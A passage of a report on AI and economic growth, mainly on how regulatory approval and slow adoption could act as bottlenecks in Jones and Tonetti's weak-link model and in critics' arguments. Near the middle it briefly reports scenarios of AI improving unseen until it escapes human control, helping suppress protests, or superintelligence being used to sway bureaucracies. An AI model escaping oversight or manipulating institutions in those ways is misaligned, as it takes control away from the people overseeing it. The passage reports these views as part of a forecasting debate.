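Here θ is the percentage by which 1% more ideas improves machines, and ⅓ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as in the earlier semi-endogenous models. Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 based on past patterns. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to growth of 19%, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

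A result so close to the threshold is fragile. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ from the rate of automation. If that rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3%.

The dates in the computer case also need care, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, while actual American growth has stayed near 2%. If machines in general began to improve like computers only in 2030, infinite income would presumably come about ten years later than in the simulation.

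The figures have changed with each version. Balsinde's (2026) *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a February 2026 talk in which full automation on past patterns led to infinite income in about two centuries. By May, the fast case on Jones's slides had growth of 13% in 2040 instead of 9.6%. Growth accelerates slowly in every version, but the dates deserve little weight.

In this model, an idea improves every machine as soon as someone has it. As in the semi-endogenous models, delaying every idea by even a year would rule out infinite income at a finite date, but growth could keep rising. A fixed delay is therefore much less severe than a permanent weak link.

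### Approval as a permanent weak link

Jones and Tonetti do not mention regulation. They expect that, for at least several decades, people will keep doing tasks such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. These tasks are hard to automate, although the law may also restrict who can do them.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives judgement as an example of a weak link, since people must still decide which hypothesis to test. In slides from May 2026, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles, but doesn't separate the technical causes of this slow spread from the legal ones. Jones also raises a possible tax on AI chips to pay for safety work in the slides, but not approval rules.

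Jones (2025) came closer to discussing regulatory delay in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed. He included among the bottlenecks "the places that we reserve for humans for whatever reason". A law would be one such reason. Conversable Economist, summarising Jones's essay, adds that organisational and political change can also be a limiting factor.

Treating approval as a permanent weak link is therefore an inference from the model. A ban on automating a task fits the model easily because it sets machine productivity at that task to zero while the law lasts, but product approval fits only under stricter conditions.

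Regulatory delay limits the whole economy only if the product awaiting approval is essential. If people can do nearly as well with an older product or one that needs no approval, the delay limits the new product without limiting the economy. The rule must also stay in force, although the more output it holds back, the more a government gains by removing it. A task that machines can't do, by contrast, stays a bottleneck whatever the government wants.

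To act as a weak link, regulation must also limit how many approvals are granted in a given period. A fixed delay postpones each approval without limiting the number granted per year, so only a capacity limit behaves like a task that people can't speed up.

Even then, approval differs from the human tasks in the model, which people must repeat for every unit of output. Twice as many patients with dementia need twice as much night care, for example, but a regulator usually approves a drug once, after which factories can make any number of doses. Jones makes a similar point about ideas in the 2025 talk, using the example of the mRNA Covid vaccine, which scientists designed once and which benefited billions of people.

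A limit on approving new designs therefore mainly affects the research equation. If machines could do every production task, the economy could still grow quickly by building more copies of what regulators had already approved, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress. Permits for individual buildings and power stations are closer to Jones and Tonetti's human tasks because each new site needs its own, so a limit on those permits would restrict copying as well as invention.

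Approval capacity also depends on the number of reviewers. In the model, people whose tasks machines take over move into the tasks that remain, so growth falls to the rate of human improvement only once the whole workforce is in the last 3% of tasks. Approval agencies are far from that point. If one worker in 10,000 now reviewed products and the share rose to one in 100, capacity would grow a hundredfold. If the number of designs grew by 30% a year, it would take about 18 years to use up that increase. Until then, budgets, hiring rules and training would limit approvals, and a government can change all three.

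Jones and Tonetti's results already partly reflect existing approval rules. Regulators operated throughout 1950 to 2023, so the past rate of automation includes any delay they caused. Lowering the 2.5% forecast to account for today's rules would count part of that delay twice. The computer case, by contrast, counts too little delay, because most computers and chips never needed a regulator's permission before sale. Applying their rate of improvement to medicine or construction assumes that approval there will be no slower.

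Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Large benefits require progress on nearly every link, but an attacker who breaks one link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. This strengthens the argument for some rules on AI. If the acceleration adds only 13% to incomes by 2060, postponing it by five years would reduce incomes only slightly for decades. The loss would be far larger in the computer case.

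### The pace of automation

Dominic Coey and Peter McCluskey have both argued that Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are too low, though neither says σ should be higher. In a July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, and attributes nearly all the gap to robots. He thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower case implies the 2040s or later.

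McCluskey argues that AI has crossed a threshold. Older machines each did one job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time, and the hardest ones took decades. Systems that carry what they learn from one task to another could take over many of the remaining tasks together. As evidence, McCluskey cites the growing length of the tasks AI can complete and similar progress on other benchmarks. Jones and Tonetti's industry data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would show little of this.

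This is a serious objection even to the computer case. That case assumes that machines improve faster, but it keeps the historical ranking of tasks, in which the last few are much harder for machines than the rest. General-purpose robots could narrow this gap. The evidence that it would narrow is stronger for cognitive work than for physical work, and McCluskey's forecast requires it to narrow for both.

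Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly argues that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, so past data may be a poor guide to how quickly ideas get harder to find. A moderate change in the exponent in the research equation, from −2 to −1, would turn the ⅓ in the formula for Φ into ½ and raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode even if machines kept improving at their past rate.

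Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that mainly speeds up further AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model that feedback loop, but the economy's other weak links would still limit its effects.

McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true only if investment can expand everything that production needs, so that all the links can grow together. McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and an agency with a fixed capacity would be another such limit. The lower σ is, the more such a limit constrains total output, whether or not people do the work.

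σ also affects how quickly the economy gets to that stage. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, with the past rate of automation, Φ is about 0.9 at σ = 0.2, about 1 at 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.5. The plausible range for σ therefore covers both steady and explosive growth.

### Ways around a bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research improves machines at all tasks at the same rate. Coey expects companies to aim research at the bottlenecks instead, because improvements there would be most profitable. The weak-link model supports this, since the bottleneck takes a growing share of spending as other tasks get cheaper, and so the reward for improving it keeps rising.

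This reply works well when the obstacle is technical, like a robot's clumsy hands, but a better machine doesn't remove the need for a permit. Companies can spend money on products that need no approval, on faster tests that a regulator might accept in place of a trial, or on lobbying. Some of these could work very well, but they all depend on how the rule is written and whether officials agree to change it.

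Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that society can build up through investment. This alone changes little, because the model already includes machines that fully replace people at a task. Those machines are scarce in the last tasks because they do them badly. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at those tasks, which is essentially McCluskey's claim about robots. If a law reserves a task for people, it makes no difference how well digital workers could do it.

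Another of Coey's suggestions, that AI may make people more productive at the bottleneck, suits approval better. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out because a person and a machine never work on the same task together in it. A reviewer could let AI check the data in an application and still make the decision. If AI took over 90% of the hours in each review, the same staff could handle ten times as many applications. With applications growing by 30% a year, that capacity would be enough for about nine years. Further gains would require more reviewers or for AI to take over part of the remaining 10%.

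Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than modeling them, so none of these replies yet includes its own growth forecast.

McCluskey's post also allows that something may keep machines out of dementia care or sport, but argues that industry can expand without those tasks. Robots could go on building factories and power stations while people still cared for patients. This resembles the earlier distinction between delays inside and outside the reinvestment loop.

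Total output, however, includes care as well as manufactured goods, and the Baumol effect would give care more weight as those goods became cheaper. An economy's stock of machines could then grow by 30% a year for some time while consumption grew much more slowly.

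## Critics who point to regulated industries

Jones and Tonetti model weak links as tasks in general, but other critics of explosive growth name the industries they expect to lag, mainly housing, energy, transport and health care. Most of these critics argue without equations, and they often mix approval rules with obstacles outside regulators' control.

### Dourado's five industries

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado observes that US productivity has grown slowly, apart from a spurt between 1995 and 2005, even though Americans adopted the internet and smartphones. He argues that the biggest industries have bottlenecks that computers did not ease, and he expects AI to leave the same ones in place.

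| Industry | Obstacle that Dourado names | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Local rules on land use | Refusal |
| Energy | Years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits | Delay, or refusal if opponents win |
| Transport | A ban on supersonic flight over the United States | Refusal |
| Transport | Federal opposition to smaller crews on freight trains | Ban on automating a task |
| Health | Clinical trials, whose cost per patient has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 | Added cost and delay |
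| Media | None | None |

Refusing a product limits growth more than delaying it, because a refused product never adds to output. If a city bans apartment blocks, none will be built there, even if robots could build one in a week.

The energy delays matter most for growth, since power stations are part of the reinvestment loop. In a discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that AI might shorten these delays by handling the legal work, and another replied that opponents of a project would use the same tools. If AI made objections very easy to write, courts might receive more than they could hear, and the backlog would hold projects up.

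Some of the obstacles Dourado cites are not regulatory. Estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most American homes in 2023, although the internet might have been expected to undercut them. He also blames most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction in the industry.

Media is the industry with few regulatory barriers, since it needs no environmental reviews and has constitutional protection for free speech. But it makes up only about 2% of world output, and people already have more to watch than they have time for. Dourado guesses that he has a million times more content available than he did as a child in Portugal, where he had two television channels, and he doubts that another millionfold increase would change his life.

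Peter McCluskey replied on LessWrong that one open industry might be enough. If chip production grew by 30% a year, it could become the main driver of faster world growth by about 2040, even if all of Dourado's big industries stagnated. The arithmetic is roughly right. An industry that starts at 1% of output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%, makes up a third of output after 17 years and lifts total growth to 12%. However, this calculation values chips at their original price. If chip prices fell faster than people found new uses for chips, the industry's share of spending would shrink. McCluskey answers that software can replace workers, so more chips would have the same effect as a larger population.

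The main weakness in Dourado's argument is that he extrapolates from computers, which never replaced people at most tasks. He gives no probability for his prediction and admits that he could be wrong, recalling that as a teenager he thought online video would never work.

### People who lose from new technology

Ben Garfinkel and the economist Ben Jones had raised the issue of regulation in their 2021 reviews of Davidson's report. Jones, who co-wrote the original weak-link paper, also explained why obstructive rules might survive.

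New technology makes some people's assets and skills worthless. If something far better replaced aircraft, airlines and pilots would lose out, and Jones expects them to try to block it. Doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers would do the same. The likely result is a refusal to automate certain work, or a ban on doing so. Jones called growth of 30% a year very unlikely, without giving a probability, but found it more plausible for a limited period such as a decade.

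This weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that governments would not give up such large gains. The gains would be spread over everyone, while the losses would fall on groups with a strong reason to organise. Jones adds that most people live in countries that fail to make full use of existing technology, where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest countries and sometimes 100 times lower. Governments have therefore failed for decades to secure large gains that were available to them. But the usual explanations for this failure, such as corruption, weak property rights and conflict, have little to do with product approval.

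Davidson replied that AI could do most of a lawyer's or doctor's work while a qualified person gave legal approval. Jones answered that if the person is still necessary, the bottleneck remains. How much that bottleneck limits output depends on how much of each person's time approval still takes, as it does with an agency's reviewers.

Davidson, like Erdil later, expected permissive regions to pull ahead, and thought others would then copy them. The argument works best for factories and data centres, which can move. Homes have to be where people want to live, and a drug approved in one country still needs approval in the next. Another LessWrong reader thought regulation did not yet cost enough for well-governed small countries to overtake badly governed large ones. The reader wrote that AI might change that, but that the United States and China may be too big for the pressure to affect them.

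Voters could also demand looser rules. One participant in the LessWrong discussion cited a prediction that once AI designs cures for conditions such as obesity, the public will force the FDA to change within five years. That seems plausible for drugs, because patients know what they are waiting for, but less likely for housing, because the people who would move into an unbuilt apartment block often live and vote somewhere else.

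### The Clancy–Besiroglu debate

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu estimate the chance of explosive growth, assuming AI that can do most or all human work. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past rate for at least a decade, which Clancy takes to mean about 20% a year per person. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, a note introducing the debate, Clancy considers growth somewhat faster than the past rate pretty likely.

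Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". The regulatory ones take several forms:

- **Delays.** New drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission and environmental assessments, and autonomous aircraft need clearance.
- **Limits on who may do the work.** Medicine, law, accounting, engineering, plumbing and cosmetology all require licences.
- **Added costs.** Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers.

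Much of the list has nothing to do with regulation. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. An AI system learning a job that nobody has written down may learn no faster than a human apprentice. People may still want live concerts with human performers, and rival advertisers could use AI mostly to cancel out each other's efforts.

Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but together they probably would, in his view. In the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, one obstacle covering 5% of the economy would still let output rise 20-fold, but ten obstacles, each covering a different 5%, would only let it double.

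Clancy expects governments to update their rules eventually, through slow democratic politics. Besiroglu answers with the argument about incentives that he and Erdil also make in their review, and adds that AI might weaken democracy. If human labour lost most of its value and AI could suppress protests, the people profiting from AI might shape the rules, which he calls very unfortunate. This scenario depends on voters losing power, so it is nearly the opposite of the argument that voters will demand looser rules.

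Besiroglu argues that researchers could compensate for slow experiments by running many at once. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs together instead of launching one and trying again a year after it fails. AI could also predict whether a drug is toxic and replace some physical tests with simulations. These methods could reduce the number of rounds of testing, but would not by themselves shorten a trial that the law requires.

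Besiroglu also proposes that a scarce resource can stop growth only if it is vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that great effort could not increase its supply tenfold. He was thinking of resources such as rare earth metals, but these conditions are also useful for judging regulatory delay. A shortage of reviewers probably would not meet them, since agencies can hire more, but a required waiting period might.

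He adds that a persistent bottleneck can make later growth more explosive, because output can catch up once the bottleneck is removed. If rules kept output at a tenth of what technology allowed, and governments then lifted them over five years, growth would average 58% a year during that time.

Clancy replies that many of these answers are speculative, and that the political ones assume AI is already very powerful. Besiroglu ends by calling any estimate from 25% to 75% reasonable.

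Besiroglu has since become more confident. In 2023 he put the chance of AI matching human abilities this century at about 80%, but in the October 2025 essay with Barnett and Erdil he called full automation inevitable. His expected timing changed less. In 2023 he expected automation to be concentrated around the middle of the century, and Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gives his date as 2045 or later. In 2026 Clancy was still questioning one of the main arguments for explosive growth, that the Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for it.

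### Hammond on institutions

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, even with cheap fusion power. He gives no probability.

Most of his reasons are not regulatory. One is that consumption takes time, so a rich collector can own a garage full of cars but can't drive them all. Another is that productivity may grow by steady amounts instead of steady percentages. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 3 points a year, and AI raises the yearly gain to 30 points. Growth would start at 30% but fall to 7.5% after ten years, because productivity would by then be 400 and still gaining 30 points a year.

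Hammond argues that present institutions cannot support the "economic throughput" that Erdil and Besiroglu envision. He thinks pushing growth through regulatory bottlenecks would require massive violations of property rights and a different institutional regime. This is close to a capacity limit, because courts, legislatures and permit offices can process only so much change in a year. They would therefore hold the economy back more as growth accelerated.

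Hammond supports the claim with an analogy. A person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly. He doesn't estimate how much change institutions can handle, or how much more they could handle with AI's help. The property-rights problem may also be easier to solve than he suggests, since a much richer society could afford to compensate people for giving up their right to object.

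### Amodei on clinical trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei takes a position between these critics and the advocates of explosive growth. He heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and therefore has a commercial interest in optimism about AI. He expects AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

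Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that are made about once a year. He thinks better researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because many were possible long before anyone made them. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to build on earlier results.

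Amodei treats clinical trials as a fixed delay of about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once and a few rounds of improvement. A year is much faster than usual, but he argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

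The forecast depends heavily on that one-year figure. Three rounds of trials would take three years at one year each, but 15 years at five years each. Amodei also assumes that trials can expand along with the number of candidate drugs. If volunteers, hospitals or reviewers ran short, the constraint would be capacity rather than a fixed delay, and running trials in parallel would no longer solve the problem. Drugs against ageing are harder still to test, because their effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that early biological signs of ageing could stand in for the final result.

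Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a response to an interview with Amodei, separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If better drug design raised that to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but none of them would arrive sooner. Better candidates would therefore help more with a limit on how many trials can be run than with a fixed delay in each trial.

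Amodei expects AI to find ways around human obstacles over time, for instance by improving the trial system or helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He also considers medicine an unusually favourable case, because people generally use new drugs once they exist, whereas regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. His forecast for biology therefore can't simply be extended to the whole economy. He calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario", which is still below the threshold for explosive growth.

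Amodei has since shifted his emphasis towards the dangers. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says it is deeply unclear whether society is mature enough to handle the power that AI will bring.

### Slow growth with rapidly improving AI

If approval rules hold back products but not AI research, economic growth could stay normal while AI becomes very capable. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar scenario, in which business continues roughly as usual until AI suddenly causes a catastrophe. A reader in the LessWrong discussion called Dourado's essay a restatement of Yudkowsky's standard position.

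Another reader there warned that AI could keep improving inside a laboratory while regulation limited its effect on the economy, so people would underestimate it until it escaped human control. On this view, if Dourado is right, AI is less likely to disrupt the economy before it becomes dangerous, but no less likely to become dangerous.

Regulatory delay matters to anyone who hopes to use economic growth as a warning sign. The researcher Paul Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* in an effective altruism forum concluded that people who hold this view should still expect gradual progress in AI, but without the economic consequences.

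Regulation could make normal economic growth much weaker evidence that no laboratory has AI able to do most work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory already has it. If such AI would have a 90% chance of visibly raising growth within a year, a year of normal growth should lower their estimate to 9%. If regulation reduces the 90% chance to 20%, the same year should lower their estimate only to 44%.

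In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that huge increases in output would favour Christiano's view, and that AI quickly mastering the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad would favour Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of doing this by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and world economic growth that year was ordinary. AI can therefore become much more capable without economic growth speeding up, but this doesn't show that regulation was the reason. Firms also need time to adopt AI, and solving olympiad problems adds little to output by itself.

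AI capability and economic growth are not fully separate, because better AI requires chips, data centres and electricity, and spending on them counts towards output. Slow permits for power stations could therefore hold back both AI research and the wider economy. Growth is most misleading as a measure of AI capability when regulators restrict drugs, housing and professional services but leave AI companies free to build.

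## Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they base their argument on how earlier technologies spread, not on an industry-by-industry analysis. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that transformative economic effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades". They call this prediction their median expectation and give no probabilities. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

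### From a new method to economic growth

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into three stages, each with its own speed limits:

- **Invention** produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Researchers can slow it by crowding around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades.
- **Innovation** turns methods into products. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that shows little about whether a company could build a reliable AI lawyer with it.
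- **Adoption** happens when people and firms use the products. They need time to learn what a product is good for, and wide use may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. (The essay calls this wider process diffusion.)

AI adds to output only once people use it, so a breakthrough in methods has little economic effect until the slower stages catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Davidson's models, by contrast, assume no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it.

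Innovation and adoption also depend on each other, because companies improve products by watching people use them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

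### Why safety-critical work comes last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. Their main evidence is a list they compiled of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression with a few hand-picked variables, and none uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

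Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, a maker of medical-records software, developed a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment. A required trial in real hospitals would probably have exposed the error, but it would also have delayed the tool's release.

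The list is good evidence that institutions change their methods slowly, but weaker evidence about why. If a newer method predicts no better than regression, institutions have no reason to switch. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research on how long these lags last and what causes them.

### Regulation and the other limits

Narayanan and Kapoor describe other limits on adoption besides regulation. The table includes examples from the essay and from their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025).

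| What slows adoption | Example | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and other legal requirements | FDA supervision of medical devices; the European Union's AI Act | Regulation |
| Liability and professional codes | Doctors risk malpractice claims if they hand decisions to a chatbot | Courts and professions |
| Learning from real use | Two decades of road experience for self-driving cars | Safety concerns, which regulators often enforce |
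| Reorganisation | Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned their layout | Firms |
| Unwritten knowledge | Firms never write down much of how they work | Firms |
| Habits | Many people try AI but use it for few of their working hours | Users |

Faster approval would remove only part of this delay. Electric power had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, even though factory owners were not waiting for regulatory approval.

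In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish the limits on AI in one profession, law. More than 70% of defendants in American debt-collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, although responding is not complicated. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people in New York fill in the response form, then asked a court to protect it from state rules against practising law without a licence. A judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the ruling. An AI service that gave the same help might also break those rules.

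Repealing the licensing rules would still leave two bottlenecks. In a contested case, both sides would use AI to produce more legal work, and neither would necessarily gain. Judges would then have more to read, so they would take longer or delegate more to assistants. Licensing rules work like a ban on automating a task, whereas judges' time limits how much work the courts can handle.

### Translating the argument into growth

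Narayanan and Kapoor offer no growth equation, so any translation of their argument into a lag or a ceiling is an interpretation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to spread gradually and at different speeds in different sectors, so stretching out the transition represents their argument better than adding a single fixed delay. A tenfold gain in output spread over 30 years would add only about 8% a year to growth. Slow adoption therefore makes explosive growth much harder but does not rule it out, since models in which investment can multiply AI workers allow far larger gains.

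The self-driving example suggests a different form, a limit on how much use can expand from one round to the next. If a company could at most double its fleet each year, going from 100 cars to 100,000 would take ten years, however good the software became. But doubling every year is much faster than 30% growth, so such a limit mainly delays products that start small. (Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit on new technology has a similar form.)

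### Slow adoption as a goal

The essay is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that when AI gains new uses with serious consequences, "we can and must regulate them". They also think societies should not let companies quickly scale up experiments on people just to improve AI. Gradual use exposes failures while they are still small, a benefit that some formal models of regulation also include.

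Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to keep every rule. They find it credible that today's requirements for high-risk AI are burdensome enough to produce a "runaway bureaucracy". For example, a law might label all uses of AI in insurance high-risk, even though using it to read scanned forms is far less dangerous than using it to decide claims.

Other rules speed up adoption. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call the trade-off between regulation and adoption a false one.

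If firms hold back because they don't know what the law allows, an approval process with clear requirements could speed them up, even if each application took a year. The growth models leave out this effect because in them a rule can only slow growth or leave it unchanged.

### Whether AI can do the work of adoption

In *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 analysis of the essay, Steve Newman reduces it to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that AI will not quickly become so general and capable that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and maintain safety measures even when dropping them is tempting.

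Newman also identifies two assumptions behind the timescale: AI needs feedback from real use to improve, and each round of use spreads about as slowly as earlier technologies did. Either assumption could be wrong. An AI trained in a laboratory to write excellent code might acquire skills that carry over to other work. Firms might also adopt AI faster because it could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to redesign jobs around them.

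The last possibility is the strongest objection to the comparison with electricity. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system might learn a firm's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff. This could shorten several of the delays in the table, including those from habits and reorganisation. It would shorten approval delays less, because even if AI prepares an application overnight, the agency still decides when to accept it and what evidence to require.

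*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, similarly argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals buy a sepsis tool only after long meetings, but doctors can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The response cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

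Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that having access to AI is different from relying on it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

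Whether aggressive adopters determine how quickly a technology spreads seems to depend on whether they need permission to use it. A company can't run driverless taxis in secret, the way a doctor can use a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Uber and Cruise took more risks with self-driving cars than Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, which left the more cautious Waymo ahead.

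The AI Futures Project also questions the driving example. It argues that learning need not take decades, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that future AI may need much less data. This is a good argument about learning to drive, but a regulator also needs proof of safety. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of crash once every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without such a crash, however quickly the software learned to drive. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but the regulator would have to allow it before seeing the proof. Good simulations could also help, if the regulator accepted them.

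The forecasters' scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and little on ordinary firms. AI companies face little regulation, and once they have superintelligence they could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. In their response, the forecasters concede that industry faces higher barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but they do not consider these barriers insurmountable. Explosive growth as economists define it would require this industrial expansion.

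Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts more of the economic argument. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that slow adoption by institutions tells us little about the technology itself. On this view, AI could spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. This is a serious objection to the word "normal", but it does not refute the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

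### Self-improvement and the later essays

Narayanan and Kapoor's views on self-improving AI have shifted somewhat. In the September 2025 guide, they wrote that AI research was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also argued that recursive self-improvement would not remove bottlenecks outside the technology, such as laws and slow organisations. In a footnote, however, they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

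By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was urging AI researchers to take self-improvement seriously. He defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In a separate note, Narayanan explains why automating tasks may not automate a whole process. People can hand over any task they can specify, but they still do the hard-to-describe work between tasks, so a human bottleneck remains. Narayanan calls this "a good thing", because it keeps people in control, and suggests that governments consider regulating fully closed loops of self-improvement. Such a rule would directly target the technological feedback loop.

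The slow spread of AI through firms offers less protection against misuse. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without first going through slow organisational change. For misuse, they therefore argue instead that society can strengthen its defences.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation in November to study bottlenecks and institutional reform. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do, but they write that advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

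### Adoption at work, 2024 to 2026

The essay reports that in August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These ranges imply that AI raises productivity by about 25% in the hours when people use it, so using it in every working hour would produce a one-time gain of about 25%. Faster adoption of 2024's AI therefore could not have produced lasting explosive growth, which would require systems that replace workers.

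Newer surveys come closer to measuring replacement. For Epoch AI, Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI published the results in August as *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026).

| Measure | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workers who say AI now handles a task they or their team once gave to a coworker or contractor | 20% |
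| Use of AI among people who do the task | 25% for maintaining records, 57% for designing software |
| People who leave all or nearly all of the task to AI | 10% for designing software, under 7% for every other task |
| Tasks that take less time when AI does part of the work | 37% |
| Tasks that take less time when AI does most or all of it | 53% |

The surveys are hard to compare because Epoch AI did not measure the share of working hours. Another Ipsos poll, *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), found that three in ten workers use AI at least weekly, and that use is concentrated among higher-paid, college-educated and white-collar workers.

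Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that more than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, AI still does only part of most tasks, and that about one in six AI-assisted tasks takes longer than before. Their critics can reply that one worker in five has already seen AI take over work a person used to do. Workers also used two-thirds of AI's output with few or no changes, so much of it seems good enough to use.

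The survey provides little evidence about the effect of regulatory approval, since few people need a regulator's permission to use AI for analysing data or keeping records. Much of the slow adoption of AI for these tasks must therefore come from habits, organisations or the limits of AI itself, and faster approval would not have changed it much.

### Waymo and the freeways

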